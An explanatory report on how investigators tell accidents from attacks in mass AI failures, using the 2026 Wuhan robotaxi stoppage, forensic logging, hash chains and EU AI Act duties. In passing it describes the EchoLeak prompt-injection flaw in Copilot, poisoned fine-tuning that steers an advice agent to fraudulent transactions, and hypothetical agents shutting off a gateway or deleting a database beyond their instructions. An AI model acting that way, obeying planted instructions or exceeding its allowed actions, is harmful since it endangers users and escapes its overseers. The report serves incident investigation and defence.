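# Telling accident from attack when many AI systems fail at once

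## What has to be told apart when many AI systems fail at once

When many AI systems fail at the same time, the cause may be an accident, such as a power cut or a faulty update, or an attack, and in the first hours the two can look the same. Few such failures have had a full public investigation, so the methods for telling accidents from attacks come mostly from the older fields of air-crash investigation, power-grid blackout research and computer security. A stoppage of driverless taxis in China in 2026 is a useful first case because months later the operator had still not made the cause public.

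On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of busy roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Their first statement, early the next morning, attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and said that nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were affected, while *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技), gives about 80 to 100. Baidu runs hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, according to the Taipei Times (2026), so part of the fleet either kept running or was not out that night.

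The police did not say which system had failed, and the company gave passengers two different explanations. One passenger saw an on-screen message about a malfunction of the driving system. Another, stuck on an elevated ring road, heard an automated message after about half an hour giving the cause as a "network issue" (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Wang also interviewed Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a break in communication between the cars and the company's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Zhu inferred this from how many cars stopped together, and did not have access to Baidu's data.

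By July, news reports were stating this as fact. The hundred-day article in 凤凰网科技 says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud (the remote computers that support them), which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made them stop where they were. A later item from the same desk, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), describes a fault in the cloud system itself. Neither names a source for its diagnosis, and the two diagnoses differ, because the link to a cloud can fail while the cloud itself keeps running.

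An official at the city's transport bureau said on 2 April that the findings would be made public. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the operator had still not disclosed the trigger or the repairs, although passengers in some outer districts had been able to call cars again since early August. In late November, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), still called the event only an abnormal stoppage and gave no cause.

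### Five explanations

"System failure" fits all five explanations an investigation has to tell apart. The Wuhan versions below are illustrations, and apart from the reported loss of contact, there is no public evidence for any of them.

A natural cause is a physical or environmental event that nobody intended, such as heat, radiation, a power cut or an unusual situation in the world. In Wuhan, a natural cause might have been a power failure at a data centre or a group of mobile-phone masts. Other people would probably have noticed, because phones or other companies' services would have dropped out in the same places at the same minute. In December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco stalled robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily said the cut had put out the traffic lights and the cars had then applied their own minimal-risk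 rule.

A design flaw is an error in how people built, configured or updated a system, made without intent to harm. If an engineer had released new cloud software that evening and it rejected the cars' log-ins, the cars would have been unable to connect to the cloud and would have stopped. Apollo Go has had smaller problems before. FintecDaily lists several cars that stalled in Wuhan's streets in July 2024 and a suspension of service that August because of a map fault.

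An external attack is deliberate harm by someone without authorised access. The attacker might have flooded Baidu's servers with traffic so that the cars could not reach them, or broken in and sent a stop order. Apollo Go's user terms, updated on 18 August, list hacking among the known risks of a ride, but also network failure, lost communications and power failure, so they don't help explain what happened in March. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a self-published commentary, reports that paid posters then spread false information about Baidu and that the company went to the police. That was deliberate harm of a sort, but it doesn't help explain the stoppage either, because it began after the cars had stopped.

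Insider sabotage is deliberate harm by someone using access that the organisation gave them. An employee with the power to halt the fleet in an emergency could have halted it when there was none. This would be very hard to recognise from the street or even from the cars, because the command would be genuine and the cars would be working correctly when they obeyed it. The same employee could have sent the same command by mistake, and the failure would then belong under design flaws if the controls made that mistake easy.

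Unintended AI action means harmful steps by an AI system that no person instructed or wanted. A car that stops because its programmers told it to stop on losing contact does not qualify. A Wuhan version would need something like an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own, maintaining the cloud. An engineer asks it to clear an error, and it does so by shutting off the gateway the cars connect through. This can reasonably be called a design flaw too, since somebody built or deployed the agent badly, but it has to be investigated differently. For an ordinary flaw, the investigator looks for the wrong setting or line of code, whereas for an agent, the investigator has to reconstruct its instructions, the information it had and the steps it took, and every line of ordinary code may be correct.

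Choosing among the five in a case like Wuhan would take the logs from the cars and the servers.

### One failure, a chain of failures, or bad luck

Investigators also have to establish how the individual failures relate to one another, and there are three possibilities:

- In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because of one cause they share: a hundred cars depend on one server, and it goes down.
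- In a cascading failure, one system's breakdown overloads or misleads the next: a data centre fails, its traffic moves to a second one, and the second collapses under the load.
- In a coincidence, unrelated failures happen to fall close together: one car has a flat battery and another a dirty sensor on the same evening.

Coincidence is easy to rule out for the Wuhan cars. If each car in a fleet of 500 independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening, the expected number of breakdowns would be 500 × 0.001, or 0.5. A hundred at once would be virtually impossible unless something connected them. Over longer periods, coincidence becomes much more plausible. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) counted Wuhan as the second mass robotaxi failure in a little under four months, after one in San Francisco. The two failures involved different companies on different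 continents and had different reported triggers, and no public evidence suggests they were related.

Common cause and cascade can occur on the same night. According to the August report from 凤凰网科技, one Wuhan passenger pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. This was a cascade if passengers from a hundred cars had swamped the call centre, but part of the common cause if the emergency calls ran over the same broken link as the cars. FintecDaily reported that a different passenger got through on the emergency button in about ten seconds, which slightly favours overload, though the two cars may have been in different parts of the network.

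### Trigger and weakness

Most failures of this kind involve at least a trigger, the event that sets off the failure, and a weakness, the flaw that lets it do harm. If the press accounts are right, the trigger in Wuhan was the loss of contact with the cloud, and the weakness was a rule that left cars standing in moving traffic. Zhu, quoted in *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (2026), a commentary on the portal Sina (新浪网), said the cars should have left the expressway, parked at the roadside, told the passengers to get out and move somewhere safe, and only then contacted the control centre.

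Tests on one vehicle would tend to miss this weakness. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) summarises the views of Chinese analysts, who pointed out that stopping can be the correct response for a single car and still endanger a whole city's traffic when dozens of cars do it together. In the first days after the stoppage, industry analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) made much the same criticism of the "safe stop", but left open whether a communication fault or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered the stoppage.

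So the public knows much more about the weakness than about the trigger. People on the ring road could see where the cars had stopped, but the cause was not visible to anyone outside the company and the inquiry. Regulators still acted on the weakness. The drafting of a compulsory national standard for automated driving finished on 16 June, and 王 reports that it requires a car to cope by itself, for instance by making a safe stop, when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Such a rule is useful whatever broke the link in March, but it does not prevent the link from breaking again.

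The five explanations overlap because the trigger may fall under one and the weakness under another. An attacker who jams the cars' radio link exploits a design flaw, and a lightning strike that knocks out the link sets off the same flaw by accident. In both cases the cars stand in the same lanes for the same two hours. A finding of only "external attack" omits the weakness, and a finding of only "design flaw" omits the trigger.

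Intent is therefore a separate question from mechanism. The mechanism is the sequence of events that led from the trigger to the harm, and intent is whether anyone meant that harm to happen. Suppose the cars recognise the genuine server by a digital certificate, a file with an expiry date, and the certificate ran out at 8:50 p.m. because nobody had renewed it. An engineer can establish that with near certainty and reproduce it in a laboratory, but this doesn't show whether the person responsible for renewing it forgot or let it lapse on purpose. Answering that takes different evidence, such as messages, working habits, a motive or perhaps an earlier attempt.

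### Why AI systems tend to fail together

Machines have always shared causes of failure, as when a factory fits a bad batch of bolts to a whole run of aircraft. AI deployments share more of these causes than most machines do. According to the commentary from 新浪网, the cloud usually updates driverless cars' detailed maps, manages traffic across the fleet and helps with difficult computations. Tech Brew concluded that centralised cloud systems leave robotaxis especially open to shutdowns. Competing companies may also rent computing from the same cloud provider, in which case a fault there affects customers who have nothing else in common.

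Automatic updates have a similar effect. A mistake in one file can reach a whole fleet of machines overnight, and those it misses are often the ones that were switched off. The sharing is less visible with language models. A bank's chat assistant and a hospital's note-taking program may look unrelated to their users but send requests to the same model from the same supplier, so a change to that model alters both on the same day.

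Training data, the examples a model learns from, can link systems that share no supplier. Rival developers train on much of the same public text and images, so their models can make the same mistake on the same unusual input, even if there is no common server or code for an investigator to find.

Average safety figures are a poor guide to the risk of many systems failing at once. In November Baidu's founder, Robin Li, put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if that is right, a hundred cars could still stop at once, because an average over millions of kilometres depends on how often cars get into trouble and hardly at all on whether they do so together.

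Sharing also makes the size of a failure weak evidence of an attack. An attacker who wants to do wide damage will look for the element that everything depends on, but an accident in that element does equally wide damage.

### What a wrong verdict costs

If investigators mistake an attack for an accident, the operator repairs whatever broke, but the attacker still has access. Other companies exposed to the same attack get no warning. The mistake is worse when the attacker is an insider, who keeps a valid password and may even help with the repair.

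Mistaking an accident for an attack leaves the real flaw unfixed while people work on defences against an attacker who does not exist. An innocent employee may also lose a job or face prosecution, or a government may retaliate against a foreign state that was not responsible. Confusing sabotage with unintended AI action can likewise harm an innocent person and leave the real cause in place, since the AI system keeps running unchanged if a person is wrongly blamed, and a saboteur can keep working if the blame wrongly falls on the AI system.

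The verdict also determines how widely the remedy should apply, and in the Wuhan case the authorities had to decide that without a published cause. China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits to any company, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg story that The Star ran as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% that day, and those of its rivals Pony AI and WeRide fell by around 2%, although both said their services were running normally. The freeze held back competitors who did not share the fault if it lay in Baidu's own servers, but its scope was about right if other companies' cars would also stop in live traffic when they lost contact. The authorisations were in force again by 23 July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*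 (2026), six weeks before FintecDaily reported that the trigger was still undisclosed.

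## Keep the records an investigation needs, and preserve them after a failure

The logs from Wuhan's cars and servers can show what happened on 31 March only if somebody had set them up to record the right things and they survived the repairs. If a server doesn't record who sent each command, investigators can't tell from its logs whether a stop order came from an engineer, an intruder or a maintenance agent. Much of what machines record lasts hours or less, because a restart clears a computer's memory and new log entries overwrite old ones. Most of the work of preserving evidence therefore has to happen before anything fails.

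### What to record beforehand

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the evidence an investigator might want from an AI system. For agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also links each record to the causes investigators can use it to test. It sorts causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted).

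These categories help with repairs but don't separate accidents from attacks, because a system factor can be an honest mistake or sabotage. Neither inventory lists administrator log-ins or hardware errors, without which an investigator can hardly test for an insider or a natural cause. With both added, the records match the five explanations roughly as follows.

| Record | What it holds | What it helps to test |
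|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What the system received, such as a question or a camera image, and what it did | Natural cause, if the inputs show an unusual situation in the world; external attack, if they contain planted instructions |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to a language model | Design flaw or insider sabotage, if the wording changed shortly before the failure |
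| Retrieved documents | Material the system looked up before answering | External attack, if someone planted a document; design flaw, if the document was merely out of date |
| Tool calls | Commands the AI system sent to other software, and the replies | Unintended AI action |
| Model version | The exact model that handled each request | Design flaw, if the failures began with a new version |
| Configuration changes | Each change to settings, code or data, with its time and the account that made it | Design flaw; insider sabotage |
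| Administrator access | Who logged in with special powers, from where, and what they did | Insider sabotage; external attack with a stolen password |
| Hardware errors | Memory faults, overheating, loss of power or network | Natural cause |

An investigator usually needs several of these records. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. The saved prompt shows what changed, but only the records of configuration changes and administrator access can show who changed it and whether that person had permission.

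Change records also have to be detailed. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company thought this may have been caused by a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A log containing only "model updated" would not have helped anyone find this out. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record the training data, human feedback and learning methods behind every new version, along with any changes to the scaffolding, the ordinary code that carries information between the model and its tools.

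Investigators need records of a system's inputs because different causes can produce the same damage. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes of the same automated vehicle with similar harm, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A database that records both as "collision" omits this difference, which the sensor data would show.

For agents, the useful records also include the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. It is unclear from the public advisories whether Copilot mistook those instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. A reasoning trace might show which happened, although it is not always a faithful account of how the model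 reached its answer.

The law sets out which measurements an airliner's flight data recorder must store, such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls. The recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of operation in a case built to survive a crash. AI systems have no such agreed list, and many of their records are stored on the computers of the company whose product failed.

Flight recorders also fail in ways that AI operators can learn from. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event because nobody cut its power in time. In December 2024, both recorders on a Jeju Air 737 stopped about four minutes before the aircraft crashed at Muan, South Korea. A recorder is no help if it depends on the thing that fails. For example, if a robotaxi sends its log to the cloud and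 keeps no copy on board, a broken link that stops the car also stops the log.

### A log that exposes tampering

Anyone with enough access can edit an ordinary log file. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data gives a different fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint depends on that entry's text and on the previous entry's fingerprint.

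A toy rule shows how this works. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds every number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint. The chain starts from 0, and the time 20:50 counts as the numbers 20 and 50. The entries are invented.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50, model 14 running | 0 × 3 + 20 + 50 + 14 = 84 | 84 |
| 20:55, account 31 sends stop order | 84 × 3 + 20 + 55 + 31 = 358 | 58 |
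| 20:57, car 12 stops | 58 × 3 + 20 + 57 + 12 = 263 | 63 |

Suppose the owner of account 31 later edits the second entry to blame account 13. The calculation now gives 252 + 88 = 340, so the fingerprint should be 40, but the log still has 58. If the owner changes the 58 to 40 as well, the third entry's calculation gives 40 × 3 + 89 = 209, so its fingerprint should be 09, but the log has 63. To hide the edit, the owner has to recalculate every later fingerprint too.

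With full control of the file, the culprit can do that, and the whole rewritten chain will be consistent. A copy of the original final fingerprint, 63, will expose the change if it is held by someone the culprit can't reach, such as another company. If the operator sends out the latest fingerprint every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of records unnoticed. The toy rule would miss about one random edit in a hundred, but real systems use much longer fingerprints. With the common SHA-256 method, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same fingerprint.

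The chain does not protect against a dishonest writer. If the logging program writes "account 13" in the first place, or leaves out the stop order, the log is false even though every fingerprint is correct. This can happen when an intruder has taken over the logging program, when the saboteur runs it, or when an AI agent writes the only account of its own actions. The remedy is a second record from a different writer. The password server might show that only account 31 had logged in by 20:55, and the car might have stored the order it received. Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component of an agent so that investigators can see what each one contributed. Separate logs also make a single false one easier to catch.

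### Clocks, signatures and build records

Comparing logs from different machines requires clocks that agree. Suppose a server's log puts a configuration change at 20:57:02 and a car's log puts its stop at 20:57:00. The change seems to have come too late to cause the stop. But if the server's clock was four seconds fast, the change happened at 20:56:58, two seconds before the car stopped.

The investigators of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada had this problem on a large scale. Many of the grid's recorders did not share a common time, so the team worked hard to establish the order of events, and it recommended synchronised recorders in its final report. Computers can set their clocks from a common source over a network. They should also log how far each clock has drifted, so that investigators can correct the times later.

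Investigators can use another record, the model's digital signature, to check whether the failed machines were running the model its developer released. To sign a model, a publisher calculates a fingerprint for each of the model's files and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for signing AI models this way in 2025.

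After a mass failure, this check is quick. The most important files hold the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If the weights on the failed machines don't match the signed list, something altered them after signing. Decaying disks would probably damage each machine's copy differently, so an identical mismatch on a hundred machines suggests they all received the same altered copy. That could still be an accident, such as a fault in the master file. If the weights match, the investigator can turn to the training, the settings and the inputs.

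A valid signature shows where a file came from, but it doesn't show that the file is safe. In 2020 intruders at the software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code into an update while it was being built. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual, and thousands of customers installed it. Similarly, a developer who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data will still sign the model. The signature also covers only the files on disk, so an operator should log the fingerprint of the weights each time a machine loads them, to show which model was running.

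Build provenance, which covers the stage before signing, is a statement of which source code, inputs and build system produced a file. An OpenSSF framework, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades how far others can trust that statement. At build level 1, the statement only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, which makes the statement much harder to forge.

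An investigator can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from its stated source and compare the two files. This rarely works for a large AI model, because training costs too much to repeat and seldom gives exactly the same weights twice. Provenance still shows the investigator which datasets and code to examine.

### The first hours

The first step after a mass failure is to pause automatic updates, restarts and deletions. In many services, management software shuts down a server that stops responding and starts a fresh one, which erases whatever was in the old server's memory. The pause may also stop a faulty update from reaching more machines. But if the failure might be an attack through a known security hole, delaying the fix leaves the hole open, so the operator should disconnect those machines from the network and leave them switched on.

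The second step is to copy the evidence that will disappear soonest. Digital investigators have long worked from an "order of volatility" that starts with a computer's memory and ends with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems, from the shortest-lived evidence to the longest:

1. The memory of the AI chips, which holds calculations in progress and which the next request may overwrite.
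2. The full text the model received for a request, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The ordinary memory of the computers that run the system.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The store of documents that the system searches.
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and the agent's own stored memory.
8. The model's weights, including earlier saved versions.
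9. The training data and the history of how developers produced the model.

The first three are mostly out of reach unless somebody arranged to capture them before the failure, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery of the chips' memory largely aspirational with current tools. An unprepared team will therefore usually start at the fourth. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence they can reach first, even when more durable evidence would be more informative, because the weights can be collected later. If hundreds of machines have failed, the team should choose a sample and include some machines that kept working, since comparing the two groups often identifies the shared element.

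Third, the team takes a snapshot, a complete copy of the current settings, software and document store, before anyone rolls the system back to an earlier version. Rollback is a very common emergency repair, but it replaces the files an investigator would want to see. The snapshot also makes replay possible, because investigators can later run the recorded inputs again on the preserved system.

The team also needs a chain of custody that starts with the first copy. For each item, the team should record who copied it, when, from which machine and by what method, along with a hash of the copy and the name of everyone who receives it afterward. If the hash still matches later, nobody has altered the copy since that first entry. The hash can't show whether someone falsified the copy while making it, so two people should make it together where possible, and at least one of them should have no administrator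 access to the failed system.

### Restoring service without losing the evidence

Preserving evidence can delay getting the service running again. The operator loses money every minute the service is down, and people may be in danger, as the passengers on Wuhan's ring road were. The length of the delay depends on what the team copies. Copying 512 gigabytes of server memory at 2 gigabytes a second takes a little over four minutes, but a full copy of the server's disks may take hours.

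Restoring service on spare machines and setting the failed ones aside preserves the most evidence, but the spares can fail too if they have the same weakness or an attacker still has a way in. Without spares, the operator can take a quick snapshot of the failed machines before rolling them back, or keep a few as a sample and repair the rest. A sample works well when every machine failed in the same way, but it may miss the important evidence if an intruder entered through a machine the operator wiped.

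When lives depend on the service, the operator should restore it at once, even if that destroys evidence. Somebody can still record each repair and its time, so that investigators later know what evidence the repairs destroyed and don't mistake an engineer's emergency command for the cause. Safety and evidence conflict less often than they seem to. For example, a crew can tow a stalled robotaxi off an expressway without switching off its computer.

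### What weights, logs or outputs alone can show

Preserved records are useful only to investigators who can access them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights, its training data and the record of its training. Grey-box access covers the deployment, meaning the prompts, logs, retrieved documents and tool calls, but not the model's internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour.

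The paper follows one invented case through all three levels. A financial-advice firm uses another company's AI agent, which can search a document store and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks, the agent begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data (the extra examples that adapt a model to a task), a corrupted document, a hidden instruction, a model update or a weakness in the transaction controls.

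| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Weights and fine-tuning data | The steering traces back to poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
| The advice firm | Prompts, documents, tool calls and policy-check logs | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator | Outputs, and whatever the others hand over | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but it could come from the model or from its inputs | Low |

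The firm's finding is more useful than its "medium" rating suggests, because it makes two of the rival explanations less likely without any access to the model. The "high" rating overstates the strength of the provider's finding, because methods for tracing a behaviour back to training examples are often approximate and hard for outsiders to repeat. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves advise treating the results as indicators rather than proof. The provider also has an interest in the outcome, because its product is under suspicion.

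The provider's finding also doesn't fully separate accident from attack. A stranger could have planted the poisoned examples on a website, an employee could have added them, or a careless contractor could have copied a fraudster's sales material into the dataset. The investigator couldn't tell which happened from the model's weights, and would need records of where the data came from and who had access to the dataset.

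The people harmed by a failure often have the least access to the evidence that best explains it. The weights and training data last for years, but the provider holds them. The firm can reach the short-lived evidence only if it had logging in place. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare secure access for investigators in advance, for example on their own premises. A regulator could then check a provider's finding without taking the model away.

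### When the provider changes the model without notice

An investigator without the weights also has to find out whether the model still exists. In the invented case, the regulator keeps transcripts and the version names that the companies reported, but later learns that the provider has updated the model. Any test the regulator runs after that will be on a different system. If the behaviour no longer appears, the update may have removed it, or the inputs may have caused it.

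Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced it. They say the field still lacks this capability. The EU's AI Act does not define it, although the Act's logging rules have a similar aim.

Until it exists, outsiders can test statistically which model they are reaching through an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts many times and compares the answers with earlier ones. Suppose a model used to answer "yes" to a question in 90% of calls. Fifty new calls should give about 45 yeses, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.1. If they give only 30, that is about seven standard deviations below what the old model would give, too far to reasonably attribute to chance.

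*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a more general test of this kind to 31 commercial services offering Meta's openly available Llama models. The outputs of 11 differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Such a test detects a change without identifying it. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, added a hidden instruction or replaced the model.

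The test also needs a sample from before the change. Anyone can produce one later from an open model's published weights, but a sample from a closed model exists only if somebody collected it before the change. A firm that depends on a closed model should therefore run the same prompts every day and keep the answers. This costs very little, and after a mass failure the test could show within minutes whether the model behind many unrelated products had changed.

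### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these practices mandatory for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure (Annex III of the Act), or because it is a regulated product or a safety part of one (Annex I). An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 postponed the logging duties but not the duty to report incidents. The current dates are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and *Article 73*.

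| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates as Article 12 |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, do the same and report serious incidents | The same dates as Article 12 |
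| 73 | Providers report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them | 2 August 2026 |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs in RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* applies unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes on the duties in Article 73 itself.

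The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident after they or the deployer become aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. It allows an incomplete first report, which is sensible because few investigators could tell an accident from an attack in two days.

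Article 73 also bars a provider from investigating in ways that alter the system and could affect later findings about the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. This protection is limited. It applies to investigations that follow a report, and by the fifteenth day most of the short-lived evidence will be gone. It doesn't clearly cover an engineer who rolls the system back just to restore service. And once the provider has informed the authorities, it doesn't have to wait for their permission.

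Article 73's current scope is uncertain. It has applied to providers of high-risk systems since August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on incident reporting that September, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendment. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

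Two of the Act's exemptions matter for mass failures. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. AI used as a safety part of a motor vehicle falls under separate vehicle legislation, so if a stoppage like Wuhan's happened in a European city, the Act's logging and reporting duties would probably not apply to the cars' driving software.

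The Act also leaves the content of the logs largely open. Article 12 requires systems to log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring their operation, but it lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that providers of other systems must work out what to log from the system's intended purpose and a risk assessment. Technical standards were meant to help, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of those requested for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

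A provider could therefore comply and still lack the log entry an investigation needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions miss failures in how people delegate work to an AI system and supervise it. If an agent deletes a database after an employee clicks "approve", an investigator also needs to know what the approval screen showed. Otherwise, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the click was negligence, sabotage or a reasonable response to a misleading summary.

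### Privacy and storage

Complete logs contain people's medical questions, business secrets and passwords entered by mistake. They are also a target for intruders, who could steal all of this at once. Companies that sell AI services have therefore limited what they keep. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

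Thirty days is enough for a sudden stoppage that everybody notices, but too short for a slow failure such as the financial adviser's, where records of the first harmful conversations might be deleted before anyone complained. Even six months may be too short if a saboteur planted a flaw a year before it took effect. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the developer can extend when an incident comes to light, with longer storage where agents handle money or other sensitive tasks. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it depends on someone noticing the failure before the default period ends.

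Storage costs vary widely with the type of system. A text service that handles 10 million requests a day at 20 kilobytes each produces 200 gigabytes a day, or 36 terabytes in 180 days, which is cheap for a company of that size to store. Five hundred robotaxis that each record 1 gigabyte of sensor data a minute for ten hours a day would produce 300 terabytes a day, or 54,000 terabytes in 180 days. Privacy is therefore the main objection to storing text for a long time, but expense is at least as serious a concern for vehicle data. A robotaxi operator could keep only the last half hour of sensor data in full detail, save it automatically whenever a car stops unexpectedly, and store a much smaller log of commands, versions and errors for longer.

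The records that best distinguish an accident from an attack are often the least likely to expose customers. Records of administrator log-ins, configuration changes, model versions and hardware errors take up little space and contain almost nothing about customers, so an operator has little reason to delete them after a month. They do track employees, so the operator needs to limit access to them.

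An operator can encrypt the text of conversations and split the key between two people, so that neither can read the text alone. It can also keep the text outside the hash chain and put into the chain only a fingerprint computed from each message and a random number. If a customer asks for a conversation to be deleted, the operator can erase the text and the random number without breaking the chain. An investigator would still see that a message had existed and when, but could no longer read it.

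## Decide whether it is one failure or several, and find what the failed systems share

Once investigators have secured the evidence, they have to decide how many failures they are dealing with. Searching for one attacker or one faulty update will waste their time if seven systems broke for seven different reasons, while repairing each system separately may leave a shared cause in place. A run of outages in the United States in November 2026 made this a public question. Most of the affected systems were ordinary networks and software rather than AI, but the same methods work for both.

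### The outages of November 2026

Seven large organisations had trouble between 12 and 17 November. Most of the explanations in this table come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Outlook email, Teams, the Copilot assistant and other services | A hidden defect in a network fix, exposed by heavy traffic and reduced capacity |
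| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The network that carries air traffic controllers' radio and radar data | A flood of data during a network upgrade |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' transactions, which arrived late | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An internal system, which delayed departures | A technology problem |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
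| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

Microsoft's outage lasted almost 24 hours (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*) and reached 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). In its final report, Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a defect in a Windows configuration that only its email service used. The defect caused the outage when some servers were down for planned maintenance, traffic from Teams had moved to the email service's gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft's engineers would normally expect the system to cope with all three at once.

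The FAA's trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November and spread to 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Departures stopped nationwide until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days (The Straits Times, 2026, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*).

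Investigators traced the surge of data to two possible sources, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the network settled after L3Harris blocked traffic from both. The recovery was good evidence that the surge came from at least one of the two sites, but it couldn't show which. Blocking them one at a time to find out might have kept aircraft on the ground for longer.

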